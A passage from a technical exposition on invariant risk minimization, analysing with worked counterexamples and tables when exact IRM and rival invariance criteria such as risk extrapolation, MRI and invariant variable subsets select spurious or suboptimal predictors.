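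Limiting the classifier's output, rather than its multiplier, can make even exact IRM select an unstable predictor. Suppose w can be any function of the features with values between −0.5 and 0.5. The stable predictor 0.5·X1 is still allowed. The expected label given X2 = +1 is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, but the best allowed prediction is 0.5 in both, so the representation X2 now satisfies the invariance constraint. Checking all 15 groupings of the inputs shows that exact IRM selects 0.5·X2, which has risks of 0.225 and 0.325 in training and 1.025 at β = 0.9. This cannot happen with a limit of 1 or more, because the expected label never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

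### Bounds in linear regression games

*Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020), the published work closest to this calculation, treats the bound as an advantage. It gives each of two environments its own weight vector and uses the sum of the two as the shared linear predictor. Each environment adjusts its own vector to minimize its own risk. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of vectors where neither environment can lower its risk by changing only its own vector.

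Without bounds, an equilibrium exists only if the two environments have the same least-squares solution. If the solutions differ, each environment keeps adjusting its weights to move the sum of the two toward its own solution, and the weights grow without end. Ahuja and colleagues therefore limit the size of every weight, which guarantees an equilibrium. Suppose that the features have mean zero, that both least-squares solutions lie within the limit, and that any feature whose coefficient differs between environments is uncorrelated with the other features. Then the summed weight on each feature is zero if its two coefficients have opposite signs, and otherwise equals the coefficient with the smaller absolute value.

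Suppose the ERM predictor of the two-bit problem is the only feature. The two environments' optimal coefficients are 1.07 and 0.92, so the equilibrium scales the predictor by 0.92, the same factor as in the calculation above. With a limit of 2, the first environment contributes 2, although a higher value would lower its risk, and the second contributes −1.08. The bound here applies to each environment's contribution, whereas in the earlier calculation it applied to the shared multiplier. In both cases, the limit prevents one environment from lowering its risk further.

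An earlier theorem in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* shows that the equilibria of such a game are exactly the invariant predictors. It assumes a class of classifiers that is closed under addition and scaling, such as linear functions or ReLU networks of arbitrary depth. A bounded class violates this assumption, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibria then need not be exactly invariant.

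They prove that, for certain linear models with hidden common causes, the equilibrium is closer to the ideal predictor than ERM is. In a two-feature experiment where the ideal weights are (1, 0), the bounded game gave (0.95, 0.05), compared with (0.34, 0.67) for ERM and (0.63, 0.44) for IRM. The experiment suits the game's rule of keeping the smaller coefficient, because the label noise in one environment is a tenth of that in the other, which makes the spurious coefficient small in the low-noise environment. In the two-bit problem, the spurious bit has a large coefficient in both environments, so keeping the smaller one removes only 8% of the ERM predictor.

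### When no classifier attains the minimum

Under logistic loss, if a feature value always occurs with the label +1, no finite output minimizes the loss for that value. Simultaneous optimality therefore fails even if the environments agree completely. Taken literally, the definition of exact IRM then excludes a stable feature because the feature predicts the label perfectly.

Kamath and colleagues repair the definition in an appendix. A representation φ is invariant if, for every ε > 0, there is a classifier w such that

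Rₑ(w∘φ) ≤ inf_v Rₑ(v∘φ) + ε in every environment e.

The infimum is the lowest value that the risk reaches or approaches. The classifier may depend on ε, but one must exist however small ε is. A fixed tolerance, which Kamath and colleagues discuss as a response to sampling noise, is a much looser requirement. With finitely many inputs, the repaired definition changes nothing where minimizers exist, and it restores the familiar criterion of a stable expected label where the label is certain.

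The repair also admits spurious features that happen to be perfect in training. Take α = 0.25 and set β = 0 in both training environments, so that color always matches the label. To make the environments differ, add a third bit that is wrong 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The expected label given X2 is +1 or −1 in both environments, so X2 is an invariant representation. Its classifiers are t·X2, with ever larger t:

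| Excess training risk ε | Output t | IRMv1 penalty per environment | Risk at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0021 | 4.15 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.00005 | 6.22 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 12.43 |

The stable predictor log 3 · X1 has a risk of 0.562 in every environment, and the zero predictor has a risk of 0.693. As the training risk approaches its infimum of zero, the test risk grows without limit. No predictor attains this infimum, so there is no exact solution to evaluate, but every predictor with training risk close enough to zero has the sign of X2 on every input.

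The original definition happens to reject X2 here, but it would also reject the digit's shape if the labels had no noise. It doesn't help under square loss, where X2 itself is the optimal prediction, has zero training risk and is what exact IRM selects. The link between color and label doesn't vary in training, so no test that compares the training environments could detect that it is spurious. This, rather than the infinite minimizer, is the source of the failure.

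A small difference between environments is enough for the exact condition to reject X2. If color mismatches the label in 1% of the examples of one environment and never in the other, the log-odds given X2 = +1 are 4.6 in the first and infinite in the second. No classifier gets within 0.0037 of the infimum in both environments, so the repaired definition rejects X2. A fixed tolerance of 0.004 would accept it.

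A minimizer can also fail to exist under square loss, even though the best prediction is always finite. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian kernel class, a set of very smooth functions that can come arbitrarily close to the expected label without containing it. This class is closed under addition and scaling, so it meets the assumption of the game theorem, but it is not closed under limits. They fix this by adding the missing limits to the class. Unlike bounding the multiplier, this does not prevent the classifier from reaching an environment's optimum.

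## When the condition holds in training but the chosen predictor fails elsewhere

Exact IRM can fail even with an unrestricted classifier, square or logistic loss, and overlapping environments. Under these conditions, simultaneous optimality establishes a stable expected label, but only across the training environments. Inferring low risk in other environments also requires the last two of the six premises, either of which can be false: the stability must extend to new environments, and the feasible predictor with the lowest training risk must also be a good choice there.

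### Too few environments for the number of spurious features

The two-bit family has only one spurious bit, but a photograph has many incidental properties. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* models data of this richer kind with stable features z_c and spurious features z_e. The label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. Given the label, z_c is Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every direction, and z_e is Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², independently of z_c. Only μ_e and σ_e change between environments. The input is an invertible function of these features, so a representation can recover them.

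In a simple example, the labels y = ±1 are equally common, and two spurious features, z1 and z2, are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and mean yμ_e. The vector μ_e is (1, 0) in the first training environment and (0, 1) in the second. Only z1 is informative in the first environment and only z2 in the second, so neither feature has a stable relation to the label. Their projection onto (1, 1)/√2 is t = (z1 + z2)/√2, which has mean y/√2 and variance 1 in both environments. For a Gaussian with mean ±m and variance 1, the log-odds of the label at t are 2mt, so in both environments they equal √2·t = z1 + z2, and the projection passes the exact test. In a new environment where μ_e is (−1, 0), the log-odds given t change sign to −(z1 + z2).

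We add one stable feature, z_c, with mean 0.5·y and variance 1. Its log-odds are z_c, and they add to those of the other features because the features are independent given the label.

| Log-odds used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy at μ_e = (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| z_c (stable only) | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| z1 + z2 (spurious only) | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| z_c + z1 + z2 | 80.7% | 38.6% |

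Exact IRM and ERM both select the last row. On the pooled data, the spurious features contribute log[(e^z1 + e^z2)/(e^−z1 + e^−z2)] = z1 + z2 to the log-odds. The ERM solution is therefore feasible, and no predictor has lower training risk.

The general theorem applies when the number of training environments, E, is at most the number of spurious features, d_e, and the means μ_e are linearly independent. There is then a direction p and a constant m such that p·μ_e = mσ_e² in every training environment. In each of these environments, the log-odds given the projection are 2m times the projection, plus a constant for the label frequencies. Adding the projection to the stable features gives a feasible predictor with strictly lower logistic and 0–1 risk than the best predictor based on the stable features alone. A second theorem covers a predictor that uses only spurious features. With equally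 common labels, it has lower error than the stable predictor in every environment where σ_e·m is larger than ‖μ_c‖/σ_c. In the example, these values are 0.71 and 0.5.

If E exceeds d_e, the theorem shows instead that, under mild conditions, every feasible linear representation with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features. The conditions exclude coincidences such as a third environment with μ_e = (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any number of environments on that line would leave z1 + z2 feasible.

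According to the paper, Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier theorem needs more than d_e + d_e/d_c environments even in a favorable case, where d_e is the number of spurious features and d_c is the number of stable ones. The new threshold is lower but still grows with d_e, and image datasets rarely come from thousands of labeled sources.

A simulation with three stable and six spurious features agreed with the theorem. With up to six training environments, IRM did about as well as ERM, and both failed when the spurious correlations were reversed. With more than six, IRM came close to the best invariant predictor. But training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

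### A nonlinear representation needs no spare dimensions

The guarantee for E > d_e covers only linear representations, while exact IRM allows any function. Consider a single spurious feature z with variance 1 and a mean of y in one training environment and 2y in the other. Here E > d_e, and z itself does not satisfy the invariance condition because the log-odds of y given z are 2z in the first environment and 4z in the second.

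But now let the representation be a bit that equals the sign of z when |z| is below a cutoff of about 3.0002, and the opposite sign when |z| is above it. Reversing the sign beyond the cutoff lowers accuracy slightly in the first environment and much more in the second, just enough to cancel the second environment's advantage. The bit matches the label 81.9% of the time in both, so it is a feasible representation. If the mean is −y, the bit is right 18.1% of the time. If the mean is 5y, z is an even better signal than in training, but the bit is right only 2.3% of the time because nearly all examples fall beyond the cutoff.

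This construction extends to any finite number of Gaussian training environments, provided that z_e is informative in each and no environment is the exact reversal of another. Lyapunov's theorem on the range of vector measures then gives a set S of values of z_e and an ε > 0 such that, in every training environment, z_e falls in S with probability ½ + ε when the label is +1 and ½ − ε when it is −1. Membership in S therefore shifts the log-odds of the label by the same amount in all of these environments. A representation that keeps z_c and this bit satisfies the IRM constraint and has lower training risk than z_c alone. So exact IRM with an unrestricted representation does not select the best predictor based on z_c in this model, however many such environments it trains on.

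This problem does not arise in the two-bit family because its four inputs can be grouped in only 15 ways, and two environments rule out all the harmful groupings. Continuous inputs can be grouped in infinitely many ways. The argument does not specify the size of ε or the shape of S, and a trained network may never find such a set. The problem is with the exact objective, and it is a reason to restrict the representation as well as the classifier.

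### When stability extends to a whole family

When the collection of environments is arbitrary, training data provides no information about the unseen ones. Kamath and colleagues therefore study environments that form a family indexed by a parameter θ, with one distribution for each value of θ.

Even when environments vary continuously with θ, a predictor that is feasible in infinitely many training environments can fail elsewhere. The paper's counterexample is a path through two-bit environments, with θ between 0 and 1. Up to θ = 1/4, α stays at 0.1 while β rises from 0 to 0.3. After that, β stays at 0.3 while α rises from 0.1 to 1. If training covers every θ below 1/4, the predictor 0.8·X1 is feasible in all the training environments, with a risk of 0.18. Further along the path, its risk rises towards 1.62, more than three times the risk of predicting zero. No predictor other than zero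 is feasible on the whole path.

The path has a corner at θ = 1/4, and analytic functions cannot have such corners. A function is analytic if it equals a power series near every point, and an analytic function that is constant on a small interval is constant on its whole connected domain. Kamath and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and every probability is analytic in θ, then almost any two training environments have the same feasible predictors as the entire family.

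The proof uses the fact that, for a set S of inputs, the expected label given X ∈ S is a ratio n(θ)/d(θ) of analytic functions. It takes equal values at θ₁ and θ₂ when n(θ₁)·d(θ₂) − n(θ₂)·d(θ₁) = 0. This difference is analytic, so it is zero either for all pairs or only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many sets S, so the exceptional pairs for all of them combined also have measure zero. For linear exact IRM, the classifier's optimality depends on the predictor's values, not only on how it groups inputs, so there are infinitely many cases, and the corresponding result requires the training parameters to fill a set of positive measure.

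The theorem offers little reassurance in practice. One example is the family with α = 0.1 + 0.8·θ⁵⁰ and β varying as well. It is analytic, and the exact distributions in two training environments, θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.4, are enough to show that X1 is unstable. But α differs by only about 10⁻²⁰ between those environments and reaches 0.58 at θ = 0.99. In any real dataset from the two training environments, this family looks just like the path with the corner. The theorem applies to exact distributions and relies on an assumption about environments nobody has seen.

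For infinite input spaces, the result for exact IRM also requires the set of training parameters to have positive measure. Kamath and colleagues left open whether finitely many environments could be enough in this case. The Gaussian construction above implies that they are not enough in general. Its distributions are analytic in the mean of z, yet for almost any finite set of training environments, some bit is stable in training and unstable elsewhere.

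### Two stable predictors, and the wrong one wins

Kamath and colleagues show that exact IRM can still select a poor predictor when the training environments identify every invariance correctly. Their example has a label of ±1 and two independent inputs, X1 and X2, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. X1 takes each value with probability 1/3. X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, and takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/3 − θ each, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3.

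The expected label given both inputs is 0.3·(X1 + X2) plus a correction that depends on θ. At (1, 1), the correction is −θ·(θ + 2/3). The corrections average to zero given X1 alone and given X2 alone, so E[Y | X1] = 0.3·X1 and E[Y | X2] = 0.3·X2 for every θ. Each input alone is therefore an invariant representation, but the pair is not. A computer search over all 511 non-empty sets of inputs confirmed that every feasible predictor uses at most one of X1 and X2, and that almost any two training environments are enough to show this.

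With half the squared error as the loss, 0.3·X1 has a risk of 0.47 in every environment. The risk of 0.3·X2 is 0.47 + 0.09·θ, because X2 is uninformative when it is 0, and the share of zeros grows with θ. If θ is negative in every training environment, exact IRM selects 0.3·X2. The risk of this predictor approaches 0.5, the risk of always predicting zero, as θ approaches 1/3, where X2 is almost always 0.

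The table adds the ERM solution for training environments at θ = −0.1 and θ = −0.05.

| Predictor | Risk at θ = −0.1 (training) | Risk at θ = −0.05 (training) | Risk at θ = 0.2 | Risk as θ approaches 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3·X1 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Exact IRM, 0.3·X2 | 0.461 | 0.466 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| ERM | 0.429 | 0.435 | 0.461 | 0.471 |
| Zero | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

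ERM has lower risk than exact IRM in all four columns. Its highest risk is 0.471, compared with 0.470 for 0.3·X1 and 0.500 for 0.3·X2. The invariance constraint forced a choice between two useful inputs, and exact IRM chose X2 because it gave lower training risk, even though X2 becomes less predictive outside the training environments. Minimizing the largest training risk instead of the sum would still select 0.3·X2, because it has lower risk than 0.3·X1 in both training environments.

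Requiring the label's whole conditional distribution to be stable, rather than just its mean, does not help either. The label is ±1, so its conditional mean determines that distribution, and conditional invariance holds for both predictors. The environments differ in how often X2 takes its informative values. Requiring the joint distribution of label and features to be stable would exclude 0.3·X2, but would have considerable drawbacks in other problems.

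If f is still calibrated in a new environment, it can become useless there, but its squared error is never more than that of the best constant, and so never more than that of predicting zero. That error is E[Y²] − E[f(X)²]. The much higher risks in the earlier examples all come from predictors that lose their calibration in the new environment.

### Stable, but not the safest choice

Sometimes the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk is not feasible, so no rule for choosing among feasible predictors can find it. An example from Kühne and colleagues shows how large the loss can be. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. X2 is also 0 or 1, and its dependence on Y can change in any way between environments. X1 equals Y when X2 is 0, and differs from Y with some probability p below one half when X2 is 1.

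Let p be 0.1. A sensible rule is to predict X1 when X2 is 0, and otherwise to predict 0.9 if X1 is 1 and 0.1 if X1 is 0. Its expected squared error is at most 0.09 in every environment. But the rule is not calibrated in every environment, because the right prediction when X2 = 1 changes with the frequency of Y = 1 among those examples. Checking the groupings of the four inputs shows that, for almost any two training environments, only the constant representation satisfies the invariance condition. Exact IRM then predicts ½ for every input, with a squared error of 0.25. It discards X1, which matches the label at least 90% of the time, because X1's reliability varies between environments.

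An informative invariant predictor can also fall short, even when finding it requires a search over functions of the inputs rather than subsets of them. Let Y, N1 and N2 be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Let X2 = k·Y + N2, where k varies between 1 and 2, and let X1 = Y + N1 + X2. No non-empty subset of the inputs has a stable relation to Y, but the difference X1 − X2 does because it equals Y + N1 for every k. With training environments at k = 1, 1.5 and 2, exact IRM over linear representations selects (X1 − X2)/2.

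With half the squared error as the loss, the risk of this predictor is 0.25 in every environment. The unstable predictor X1/3 has a risk of 0.167 at k = 1, 0.111 at k = 2, and values in between for the other environments. Its risk is lower in every environment because X2 always carries some information about Y, which the invariant predictor does not use. If k could also be 0, X2 would be pure noise in that environment, and no predictor could have a worst-case risk below 0.25.

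### Sufficient conditions for worst-case optimality

The case k = 0 suggests a general condition. Let f* be the expected label given the stable features, and assume that the label's distribution given these features is the same in every environment. Suppose also that for every environment e there is an environment e′ in which the stable features have the same distribution as in e, but the remaining inputs add no information about the label. No predictor has a lower risk than f* in e′, and f* has the same risk in e′ as in e, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than f*.

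Kühne and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for predictors based on a particular stable subset of the variables. Their theorem also covers partner environments that are reached only in the limit. In the two-bit family the partner is β = 0.5, and in the example with θ it is the limit at 1/3. The coin-toss example has no partner, because no change to X2 makes X1 useless. Unlike the theorem of Ahuja and colleagues, this argument does not require constant label variance.

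That f* is optimal does not mean that exact IRM finds it. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give conditions under which every solution of an IRM problem has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors. They split the input into two parts, X1 and X2, and consider all distributions that share one fixed conditional distribution of Y given X1. Everything else can change, including the relation of X2 to the label, so partner environments always exist. The theorem does not assume linearity, Gaussian noise or a specific causal model. It does need the following:

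- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of X1.
- The representation has more dimensions than X1.
- For square loss, Y given X1 has a continuous density. For cross-entropy, every value of X1 leaves at least two labels possible.

Representations and classifiers must also be continuous. Under these conditions, Toyota and Fukumizu show that every invariant representation depends on the input only through X1. The coverage and dimension requirements ensure training can recover the expected label given X1. The last condition for cross-entropy keeps the best log-odds finite.

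The theorem uses conditional invariance as its constraint instead of simultaneous optimality. These constraints coincide for cross-entropy but not for square loss with a numerical label, so the square-loss result does not apply directly to exact IRM.

The first condition is the main restriction. It correctly fails in the Gaussian example, where z1 + z2 is continuous and is invariant across the training environments but not beyond them. But it also fails in cases where exact IRM works. A representation that maps every input to zero is invariant across the training environments whenever they all have the same label frequencies. It is not invariant across all the distributions in the theorem, because changing how often each value of X1 occurs changes the label frequencies (unless X1 is irrelevant to Y). The first condition therefore requires the label frequencies to differ between training environments.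 In the two-bit family they never do, yet exact IRM still selects the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk, because the zero predictor has a higher training risk and so is not selected.

A weaker condition that covers only representations good enough to be selected in training might be enough. Toyota and Fukumizu note that nobody has yet found which training environments satisfy their condition in this general setting. The known sufficient conditions, by Peters and colleagues and by Arjovsky and colleagues, are for linear models.

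## Other definitions of invariance and their own counterexamples

Simultaneous optimality requires the best classifier to be the same in every environment. A definition of invariance could instead hold fixed the risk, the average prediction for each label, the joint distribution of label and features, or the label's relation to a chosen subset of the inputs. In the two-bit family at α = 0.1, with training environments β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, linear exact IRM selects the false solution f₁ = 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2. This solution is not invariant under any of these four definitions. But the definitions give wrong answers on other problems, and most of their errors already appear in the Gaussian example that motivated IRM.

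### Equal risk

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) aims for predictors with

Rₑ(f) = Rₑ′(f) for all training environments e and e′.

The practical method, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the training risks to the ERM objective, because a risk that differs a little between training environments may differ a lot when the same kind of change goes further. f₁ fails the exact condition because its training risks, 0.151 and 0.167, differ.

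In the two-bit family, exact equal risk does better than linear exact IRM, because it leads to the stable predictor for every α. With a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β as before, the risk of the general predictor f = w1·X1 + w2·X2 + c + d·X1·X2 under half the squared error is

½(1 + w1² + w2² + c² + d²) − a·w1 + b·(a·w1·w2 + a·c·d − w2).

Only the last term depends on β, so if the risk is equal at two values of β, the last bracket must be zero. The rest is smallest when w1 = a and the other three weights are zero, which gives a·X1.

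Krueger and colleagues derive equal risk from robust optimization. Minimizing the largest training risk protects against every weighted average of the training environments with non-negative weights. Their method MM-REx allows weights down to a negative limit λ_min, provided they sum to 1, so it also covers environments outside the training range. In the two-bit family this extrapolation is exact, because the risk of a fixed predictor is linear in β. The test risk at β = 0.9 equals 14 times the training risk at β = 0.25 minus 13 times the training risk at β = 0.2. For f₁ this gives 0.382, its actual test risk.

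A limit of λ_min = −5 is enough to select the stable predictor in this example. The weights 6 and −5 correspond to β = 0.5, where the spurious bit is a coin toss and no predictor has a risk below 0.18. The predictor 0.8·X1 has a risk of 0.18 at every β, so its worst-case risk is the lowest possible. Swapping the two weights corresponds to β = −0.05, which is not a probability. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation can produce such impossible distributions.

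V-REx reaches the same answer only with a large penalty weight. The risks of f₁ lie only 0.008 from their mean, so their variance is about 0.00007. The summed training risk of f₁ is also 0.042 lower than that of 0.8·X1, so the weight on the variance has to exceed about 610 before 0.8·X1 scores better.

### Equal risk and the linear condition together

IRMX, the proposal of Chen and colleagues, combines the IRMv1 penalty with the variance of the risks. For odd predictors in the two-bit family, the algebra is short. Comparing two environments under each condition gives

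linear condition: 2a·w1·w2 = w2,

equal risk: a·w1·w2 = w2.

If w2 is not zero, the first equation gives w1 = 1/(2a) and the second gives w1 = 1/a, a contradiction. So w2 = 0, and the linear condition leaves only the zero predictor and a·X1.

Chen and colleagues describe the benefit in terms of Pareto optimality. A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The stable predictor is not Pareto optimal for training risk and the IRMv1 penalty alone, because f₁ beats it, but it becomes Pareto optimal when the variance of the risks is added as a third objective. This adds another weight to tune, and Chen and colleagues note that a fixed weighting can miss some Pareto optimal solutions.

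They also state, in an informal proposition, that IRMX recovers exactly the invariant predictors on two-bit problems. If this means every predictor that satisfies both conditions, it holds for odd predictors but not in general. At α = 0.1, take

f = 0.4·X1 + 0.4·X1·X2,

which predicts 0.8·X1 when X2 is +1 and zero when X2 is −1. It satisfies the linear condition and has a risk of 0.34 in every environment of the family. But when both bits are +1 it always predicts 0.8, while the average label there is 0.946 at β = 0.2 and zero at β = 0.9. Its errors at different inputs cancel twice over, once in the slope and once in the risk. Such predictors never win, however. Under both conditions the risk is (1 − a·w1)/2 and w1 is at most a, so a·X1 always has the lowest.

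### When the label noise changes

The equal-risk criterion penalizes a predictor for having higher risk in a harder environment. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise that no predictor could remove, and that IRM has the advantage when some environments are inherently noisier.

This weakness reverses the answer in the Gaussian example, where the variance σ² of both X1 and the label noise is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The risk of a linear predictor w1·X1 + w2·X2 is

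½·[σ²·(w1 + w2 − 1)² + σ²·(w2 − 1)² + w2²].

The risk is the same in both environments only if both squares that multiply σ² are zero, which means w2 = 1 and w1 = 0. So X2, the effect of Y, is the only linear predictor with equal risks, and the condition rules out X1, the cause. The last column below shows what happens if σ² is 10 and the variance of the noise in X2 rises from 1 to 100.

| Predictor | Risk at σ² = 10 | Risk at σ² = 20 | Risk with a noisier X2 |
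|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, X1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Anti-causal, X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| ERM, 0.0625·X1 + 0.9375·X2 | 0.459 | 0.479 | 43.96 |

Linear exact IRM selects X1 here. Equal risk would also select X1 if the noise in Y stayed fixed and the noise in X2 varied during training. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can be enough to discover causal structure, but no such result can cover a case like this one, where the noise in Y changes.

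Without X2, no linear predictor has equal risks in the two environments. A more flexible function of X1 can still equalize them if it is chosen to make large errors on inputs near zero. Such inputs are more common where σ² is 10, so the errors raise the risk more there than in the other environment, and errors of the right size make the two risks match. Krueger and colleagues warn about models that make equally bad predictions everywhere, and this is an extreme case.

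### A stable average prediction for each label

Exact IRM holds fixed the average label for each prediction. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* swaps the two and requires

E[f(X) | Y = y] to be the same in every training environment, for every label y.

The paper calls this condition MRI, short for "mirror reflected IRM", and motivates it by what it considers a design flaw in IRM. With an unrestricted classifier and square loss, a feasible predictor satisfies E[Y | f(X) = t] = t in each environment. IRM thus achieves invariance indirectly, by making the conditional expectation in every environment equal the same value t.

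With a linear classifier, the condition becomes E[f(X)·Y] = E[f(X)²]. The right-hand side is an average over the environment, so both sides can change together from one environment to another. For f₁, both sides are 0.698 at β = 0.2 and 0.665 at β = 0.25, so the condition holds in both environments even though the two sides change value. This explains why linear exact IRM fails, but it is not an objection to exact IRM with an unrestricted classifier, where the common term is constant.

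MRI rejects f₁, whose average prediction for Y = +1 is 0.698 in one environment and 0.665 in the other. The simplified version, MRI-v1, which only compares E[f(X)·Y] between environments, also rejects it. In the two-bit family this quantity is a·w1 + b·w2, and only b differs between environments, so the quantity is stable only if w2 = 0. The feasible predictor with the lowest training risk is then a·X1.

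The paper also tests whether linear exact IRM fails because it has one more equation than it needs to compare environments. Dropping that equation does not help. The relaxed version requires only that the slope be equal across environments, not that it be zero. In the two-bit family, this allows w1 = 1/(2a) with any w2. At α = 0.1, the relaxed version selects 0.625·X1 + 0.275·X2 over the stable predictor because its average training risk is 0.158, compared with 0.18 for the stable predictor.

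For linear problems, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* proves a guarantee for MRI-v1. Suppose the input is an invertible linear function of stable features z_i and spurious features z_s, and f = w_i·z_i + w_s·z_s. The condition then says that

w_i·E[z_i·Y] + w_s·E[z_s·Y]

is the same in every environment. The first term is constant by assumption, so w_s must be perpendicular to every difference between the environments' vectors E[z_s·Y]. If there are more environments than spurious features and these vectors are in general position, the differences span the whole space, and w_s = 0. The theorem needs neither binary labels nor Gaussian noise, unlike the comparable result for IRM in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The constraint is also linear in the weights, so with a convex loss the problem is convex and has no separate false solutions in which training could end.

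The paper's experiments include a version of Colored MNIST with α = 0.1, training environments at β = 0 and 0.2, and a test environment at β = 0.9. The paper used an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts a multiplier for each constraint during training, to enforce the constraints more closely than a fixed penalty does.

| Method | Training risk | Test risk | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
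| ERM | 0.13 | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 90% |

IRMv1 and MRI-v1 are about equally accurate, but IRMv1's test risk is far above its training risk. We would expect this pattern from a false solution such as f₁, which makes the right decisions with the wrong confidence. The paper warns that accuracy alone cannot reveal such a failure.

### Where the mirrored condition fails

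*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* states that MRI assumes more than IRM does. MRI requires that the distributions of the label and of the stable features stay the same across environments. A simple shift in the inputs violates this assumption.

Let Y be X1 plus noise of variance 1, and let X1 have variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. Y depends on X1 in the same way in both environments, and the expected label given X1 is X1 in both, so exact IRM accepts X1 as a predictor. But E[X1 | Y] is 0.5·Y in the first environment and 0.8·Y in the second, because extreme labels are more likely to come from extreme inputs when X1 varies more. MRI therefore rejects this predictor. MRI-v1 also rejects it, because E[X1·Y] rises from 1 to 4. If X1 is the only input, the only linear predictor that MRI-v1 accepts is zero.

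A shift in label frequencies has the opposite effect. Suppose the stable bit X1 has α = 0.1, and the share of positive labels is 50% in one environment and 80% in the other. The average of X1 given Y = +1 is 0.8 in both, so MRI accepts X1. The expected label given X1 = +1 rises from 0.8 to 0.946, so exact IRM rejects it. Whether X1 should be accepted depends on how the data arise. Krueger and colleagues point out that when the label causes the inputs, it is more sensible to assume that the label frequencies change while the distribution of the inputs given the label stays fixed.

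In the Gaussian example both distributions change, and the two versions of MRI fail in different ways. E[X1 | Y] is Y/2 and E[X2 | Y] is Y, whatever σ² is, so every linear predictor satisfies the full MRI condition, and minimizing the training risk gives the ERM solution. For the simplified version, MRI-v1, E[f(X)·Y] is σ²·(w1 + 2·w2), which stays constant as σ² changes only if it is zero. Every predictor that satisfies MRI-v1 is therefore uncorrelated with Y, and the best of them is the zero predictor. The full condition implies MRI-v1 only if the label distribution is fixed, because E[f(X)·Y] also averages over the labels.

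### A stable joint distribution

A much stricter condition fixes everything about the label and the features at once:

the joint distribution of (φ(X), Y) is the same in every training environment.

f₁ fails because even the distribution of its output changes. The two bits agree in 74% of examples at β = 0.2 and in 70% at β = 0.25, so f₁ makes its confident predictions less often in the second environment.

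This condition would fix the θ example, in which exact IRM chose X2 over the safer X1. X2 violates it because how often X2 is 0 depends on θ, so 0.3·X1 becomes the best feasible predictor. More generally, any predictor based on a representation with a stable joint distribution has the same risk in every environment, because its risk depends only on that distribution.

But the joint distribution includes the label frequencies. If these differ between environments, no representation satisfies the condition, not even a constant one. Good features can also fail the condition when only the input distribution changes, as in the example where the variance of X1 rises from 1 to 4.

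Adversarial domain adaptation leaves the label out of the invariance condition and matches only the distribution of the features across environments. Training fits a second network to predict the environment from the features and adjusts the representation to make that prediction fail. Krueger and colleagues object that such methods force the model to predict each class at the same rate in every environment, which is a mistake when the class frequencies differ. Feature matching can also fail when the class frequencies are equal, as they are in the two-bit family. The spurious bit X2 is +1 half the time at every β, so it satisfies the matching condition, and so does X1. The pair does not, because the bits agree more often in some environments than in others. At the Colored MNIST values, X2 has a lower training risk than X1, so exact feature matching selects X2, the color.

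### Invariant subsets of variables

Kühne and colleagues avoid learned representations. They look for a subset S of the input variables such that

the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every environment,

and then predict the expected label given X_S. In the two-bit family this leaves only 0.8·X1 and the zero predictor at α = 0.1. f₁ uses both bits, and the pair does not have a stable relation to the label.

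The direct causes of Y always form such a subset if no intervention acts on Y itself. They may leave useful information out. Suppose an insurer predicts claims from the number of safety features in a car, which affects the risk of an accident, and from the car's color, which only correlates with it. Customers who want a lower premium can choose another color without driving any more safely, so the insurer should ignore color. But it can safely use a consequence of Y that nobody can manipulate. The "stable blanket" includes such variables. It consists of

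- the direct causes of Y,
- the direct effects of Y that are neither open to intervention nor downstream of an effect of Y that is,
- the other direct causes of those effects.

Kühne and colleagues prove that in every environment, the predictor based on the stable blanket has no higher risk than any predictor that doesn't use the manipulable effects of Y or anything downstream of them. This includes the predictor based on the causes of Y alone.

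This comparison holds the environment fixed. If people choose their environment in response to the predictor, the order can reverse. In one example from the paper, the cause-based predictor has a squared error of 1/4 in the first of two possible environments and 2/9 in the second, while the stable-blanket predictor has 1/4 in the first and 0 in the second. People with a particular objective choose the second environment in response to the cause-based predictor and the first in response to the stable-blanket predictor. The cause-based predictor's error is then 2/9, which is lower than the stable-blanket predictor's 1/4.

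Kühne and colleagues give three reasons for preferring subsets to learned functions. One is that simultaneous optimality can be too weak, for example under 0–1 loss, although they note that using a different loss fixes this.

Another reason concerns interventions that change several variables together in training but separately later. Their example has independent noise variables with variance 1 and a shift δ that depends on the environment:

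Y = noise, X1 = δ + Y + noise, X2 = δ + noise.

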